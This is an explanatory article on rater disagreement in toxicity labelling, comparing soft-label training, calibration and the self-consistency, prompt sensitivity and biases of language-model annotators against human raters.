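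Most projects have neither repeat ratings nor ten questions per comment, but many keep their raters' individual labels. Those projects can train a classifier on the split between the labels instead of the majority label. If three of ten raters call a comment toxic, the training target is 0.3 instead of 0, and training penalizes predictions too close to either 0 or 1.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on language inference, politeness and images. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the raters' splits on all three, with no significant loss of accuracy. The paper gives the average reduction in distance as 32%, but its results show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. On politeness, the subject closest to toxicity, the distance fell by 16% and accuracy stayed at 52%.

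Part of that gain may come from correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require soft-label training. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, separated the two effects on Instagram comments that five people had rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Raters disagreed a great deal: all five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis. The researchers measured each model by its Brier score, which here adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares for mild, moderate and severe. Lower scores are better:

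| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Same model, with its confidence reduced by a single adjustment | 0.182 |
| Same model, with a finer adjustment based on majority labels | 0.164 |
| Same model, with an adjustment based on the raters' splits | 0.144 |
| Trained on the raters' splits, then adjusted in the same way | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible score with five raters | 0.069 |

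Temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by one number so that its confidence matches how often it is right. This single adjustment accounts for half of the possible improvement. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels improved the final score by only 0.007, though the gain appeared every time the training was repeated from a new starting point. Singh and colleagues compared soft-label training with majority-label models that had not been temperature-scaled, so their results probably overstate the benefit of soft labels.

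The adjustment based on raters' splits worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it with one randomly chosen label per comment instead of all five, because it has only 12 parameters and they estimated these from the whole collection. However, on *ConvAbuse*, a second dataset about abuse, it was no better than temperature scaling, which achieved only 27% of the possible improvement.

These results don't cover the mildest comments. Bisharat and colleagues analysed a comment only if at least three of the five raters considered it cyberbullying, and they set aside any "not cyberbullying" answers to it. The main analysis therefore excluded comments that only one or two raters found slightly abusive. Their models learned to separate mild from moderate abuse but didn't learn to separate harmless comments from slightly abusive ones.

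*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* includes the lower end of the scale. The researchers tried to predict how widely the ratings of each comment spread, using about 106,000 comments from Kumar and colleagues' five-step toxicity survey. When they trained models on the share of ratings at each of the five steps, instead of the share in a yes-or-no split, the average squared error in the predicted variance fell from 2.20 to between 1.06 and 1.18. Some of that improvement is probably automatic, since a yes-or-no split cannot represent the distance between "slightly" and "extremely" toxic.

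The models were hardly better at identifying which comments would divide people. The correlation between predicted and actual spread was 0.29 with the yes-or-no share and about 0.30 with the full splits. With five raters per comment, the measured spread is very uncertain, which limits how high this correlation can be. A comment's wording may also be a weak predictor of whether raters will disagree.

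The paper also uses the graded answers to measure how far raters split into opposing camps. Its "opposition index" is 0 when all ratings fall at one end of the scale and 1 when half fall at each end. But the index counts "slightly toxic" as part of the low end, so it measures polarisation, not slight toxicity. It also can't show whether raters who objected would object again.

### How much detail can a few raters support?

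A soft label from a handful of people can give a classifier a misleadingly exact target. If 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic but none of its four raters do, the target is 0. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested a possible remedy on images by training on the individual labels one at a time instead of on their average. With few raters per image, this method predicted the raters' splits better than soft labels did in all 12 comparisons. With every available rater, the two methods did equally well. Keeping the labels separate may therefore work better for a toxicity project with four raters per comment, but nobody has shown this.

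Claims that soft labels make classifiers more accurate need a further check. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* points out that studies sometimes compare new labels from many people with an older, single label. If the new majority label corrects mistakes in the old one, accuracy will rise even if the split between raters adds nothing. A fair comparison uses the same raters' labels for both soft-label and single-label training.

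Having few raters also makes testing harder. Bisharat and colleagues estimated by simulation that even a model that perfectly predicted how all potential raters would divide would have a Brier score of 0.069, because five raters are only a sample of them. A test with a target score of 0 would penalise that model for chance differences it couldn't have predicted.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest on rater disagreement with two tasks. In the first, models predict how the raters' answers split. In the second, they predict the label a particular rater gave. The first task can't distinguish the two comments that score 0.3, since 0.3 is the right answer for both. The second task can reward a model for predicting which three people always object to the first comment. On the second comment, even a perfect model would get about 30% of the labels wrong, and without repeat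 ratings the organisers couldn't tell whether those errors came from the model or from inconsistent raters.

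## Are language models more consistent raters than people?

When the model and prompt stay the same, language models usually repeat their own toxicity labels more often than people do. Their labels change much more when the prompt or answer scale changes. A consistent label may also be one that most people would reject, and it can hide the fact that a comment is borderline.

### What a repeat means for a model

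A language model rates a comment by responding to a prompt that contains instructions, the comment and the possible answers, such as the letters A to D for Jigsaw's four steps. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it draws each token with the probability the model gave it.

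If there are only two possible answers and "toxic" has probability $p$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 60%:

| Temperature | Chance of "toxic" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% |

The model and the comment are the same in every row, so a researcher can get almost any level of self-agreement by changing one setting. No such setting can remove the momentary noise in a person's ratings.

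A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite tests in which models repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested three models at six temperatures. Higher temperatures generally made the labels less repeatable but did not consistently lower accuracy.

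Running the same prompt again in a fresh session tests consistency more cleanly than showing a person the same comment twice. The person may remember their first rating and repeat it, but the model has no record of its earlier answer. Rewording the prompt or changing the scale tests how much the label depends on how the question is presented. Kern and colleagues tested this with crowd workers by giving them different screen layouts.

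### Running the same prompt again

*"You" Is Not Toxic* includes a large test of this kind. Two models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled about 60,700 comments from Civil Comments on the four-step scale, then labelled them again in a later batch. Haiku switched between toxic and not toxic on 2.4% of the comments, and Sonnet on 2.5%. Kappa between the two runs was 0.93 for Haiku and 0.94 for Sonnet.

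Gordon and colleagues found cases in the same collection where a person had rated the same comment more than once, and people changed roughly a fifth of their labels. Those cases probably included more borderline comments than usual, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between people and models.

Even so, Haiku could answer either way on at least 4.8% of the comments. This assumes that each answer has a fixed probability, in which case a comment's label can change at most half the time.

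In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment. The models labelled hate speech and offensive language three times under each of 12 prompt designs, at a temperature of 1. The median kappa between runs of the same design was 0.91. Kappas were far lower, at 0.27 and 0.49, for crowd workers who relabelled offensive or hateful texts after at least two weeks. The experts who labelled *ConvAbuse* reached 0.89, and the French rater reached 0.96. These studies used different texts, so the ranking is only approximate.

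Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was unsteady, with a kappa that ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the design. Clearer instructions may not help such models. *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* (Martins dos Santos, 2026) found that labels from Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size, became less stable when it was given an explicit definition of hate speech. By contrast, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that clarifying vague instructions for classifying political texts increased agreement among people, and between people and models.

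### An expert and three model families

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert and three language models repeat a task unrelated to toxicity. They divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and Qwen each did it ten times.

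The expert placed the boundaries between segments fairly consistently (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29). Kappa for the models' labels was 0.50 to 0.85. In many of the expert's changes, a function only began one piece of text earlier or later than before. Kappa counts the text between the two starting points as disagreement, so the low scores probably overstate how much the expert's interpretation changed.

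The single expert had also designed the categories, and choosing among seven functions for a passage of myth is much harder than deciding whether a comment is toxic. The models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert had months to reconsider. A person needs a delay to forget the earlier labels, though a delay alone wouldn't change an unaltered model's answers. Shvets therefore compares the levels of consistency only loosely, and suggests retesting the expert after a short interval to separate gradual reinterpretation from uncertainty in the moment.

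### Changing the prompt or the scale

When Reiter and colleagues compared different prompt designs for the same model, the median kappa fell from 0.91 to 0.76. They used each design's most common answer over three runs, so random variation between runs explains little of the drop. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about hate speech and offensive language together, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked for a confidence score. Depending on the model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

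No simple correction would remove these effects, because putting six tweets in one prompt made three models label more tweets as hate speech and four models label fewer.

The share of positive labels also varied more across the models' prompt designs than across the five layouts people used, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points for models and 2.7 to 3.3 for people. But the two sets of designs were different, and each figure for people combined the labels of many workers, whose individual reactions to a layout could partly cancel out. The comparison therefore measures how stable a dataset is, and doesn't show that a typical person is less sensitive to design than a model.

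*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, from October 2026, compared four answer scales by combining them with ten models and three levels of prompt detail in 120 designs. Each design rated 521 sentences that another model, Grok 4.1, had written at varying levels of toxicity. For comparison, 15 people rated each sentence on the seven-step scale, where 1 is "not at all toxic" and 2 is "slightly toxic".

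The researchers converted all the models' answers to a range of 1 to 7. In the table, bias is the absolute difference between a design's average rating and the human average. Error is the average distance between a design's rating of a sentence and the human average for that sentence.

| Scale given to the model | Average bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
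| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The models look accurate on average because their biases are small, but an error of 0.6 is more than half the distance between "not at all toxic" and "slightly toxic". The models did slightly better on the finer scales, perhaps partly because those scales require less rounding. Even a model that matched the human average perfectly would be off by about a quarter of a point if it had to answer in whole numbers from 1 to 7.

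Changing only the scale moved a design's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because of the scale from −3 to 3. Its midpoint, zero, converts to 4, "moderately toxic", but the researchers suspect that models treat zero as neutral. If a model gave zero to one harmless sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3. The other scales differed by an average of only 0.07.

The most detailed prompt reduced the average error from 0.68 to 0.50. It explained each point on the scale, but it also added examples and a procedure for reasoning, so the explanations alone may not account for the improvement. The people saw only the 1-to-7 scale, so it's unknown whether the other scales would have shifted their ratings as much.

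### Reading a graded score from a model

A model's yes-or-no label discards information that the model has already computed. On Jigsaw's four-step scale, where A is "very toxic" and B is "toxic", *"You" Is Not Toxic* turns the probabilities of the four letters into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_A + p_B}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

If A has 5%, B 25%, C 10% and D 60%, the score is 0.30, although the most likely answer is D, "not toxic". On a seven-step scale, researchers can instead multiply each step's number by its probability and add up the results. If a model gives "not at all toxic" (1) a probability of 60% and "slightly toxic" (2) a probability of 40%, the score is 1.4.

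Another way to estimate the probability that a model will answer "toxic" is to run the prompt many times and average the answers. At a temperature of 1, the share of "toxic" answers approaches that probability, but an estimate from ten runs is as imprecise as one from ten raters. Repetition made the results more stable in *Introducing HALC* (2025), where two models classified 100 comments up to 50 times each by whether they discussed climate change. At a temperature of 0, averaging adds almost nothing, because nearly every run gives the same answer. Averaging is most useful for models that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on what the model wrote in that run.

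Neither score necessarily matches the share of people who would call the comment toxic. The probability measures how likely the model is to produce a token, and running one model many times is more like asking one rater repeatedly than asking a crowd. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the two toxic answers a combined probability above one half for 57% of the Civil Comments posts, while human majorities called 7.6% of them toxic. Raising the cut-off made Qwen flag as many comments as the crowd did, but its agreement with the crowd's labels was still low (kappa = 0.22).

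A model can match the average human rating without matching the spread of human ratings. In the comparison of scales, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.68 among the people but 0.96 among the 120 model designs. A model that always gave the human average would have no error against that average, but its answers wouldn't show how much people disagreed.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model repeated its own label than to whether people agreed with that label. Asking about confidence also changed the labels, raising the share marked as offensive language by 2.3 percentage points on average. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered average confidence for that category by 6.6 points, although the tweets were the same.

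### A stable answer to a borderline comment

Suppose half of all raters would call the both-parties comment toxic, and a model gives "toxic" a probability of 45%. At a temperature of 0, the model would label the comment "not toxic" in all five of five runs. Five people would all give the same label only about 6% of the time, so their labels would usually show some uncertainty about the comment. The model's labels look the same as those for a plainly harmless comment, and more runs wouldn't change that.

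Self-agreement also can't reveal an error that the model repeats. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the models gave highly repeatable verdicts (reliability above 0.95) yet strongly favoured one position on the page. For one, Qwen 3 8B, the reply in the favoured position won 69% of the time, even though each reply appeared in both positions.

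When labeling toxicity, the Claude models agreed with their own earlier labels much more than with people. Haiku's kappa was 0.93 with its earlier labels but 0.24 with the human majority. A single human rater's kappa with the majority of the comment's other raters was 0.43, which is not high, since the single rater flagged only 60% of the comments that majority called toxic. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments the human majority called toxic, but it also flagged 19% of the non-toxic ones, compared with about 6% for the single rater.

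Haiku's extra flags covered about 17% of all comments, and only 2.4% of labels changed in the second run, so at least 86% of the extra flags must have recurred. A majority vote among different people partly cancels their errors, but rerunning Haiku any number of times would not remove these repeated flags.

Much of the pattern arises because Haiku is more likely to flag comments that contain second-person words. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that no rater had objected to in any way, it flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. Some of its flags may well reflect slight toxicity that a majority vote leaves out.

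The human majority is also a variable standard. When a separate group of raters saw the comment that each reply was answering, they called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Haiku showed the opposite pattern across the larger collection, flagging 31% of replies with that context and 22% without it.

Comparing different models may identify borderline texts better than rerunning one. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed more on the texts that also divided the students. But models can share an error, and a panel of the seven models in *"You" Is Not Toxic* could easily agree that a harmless reply was toxic. All seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none, even when they flagged no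 more comments overall than the crowd did.
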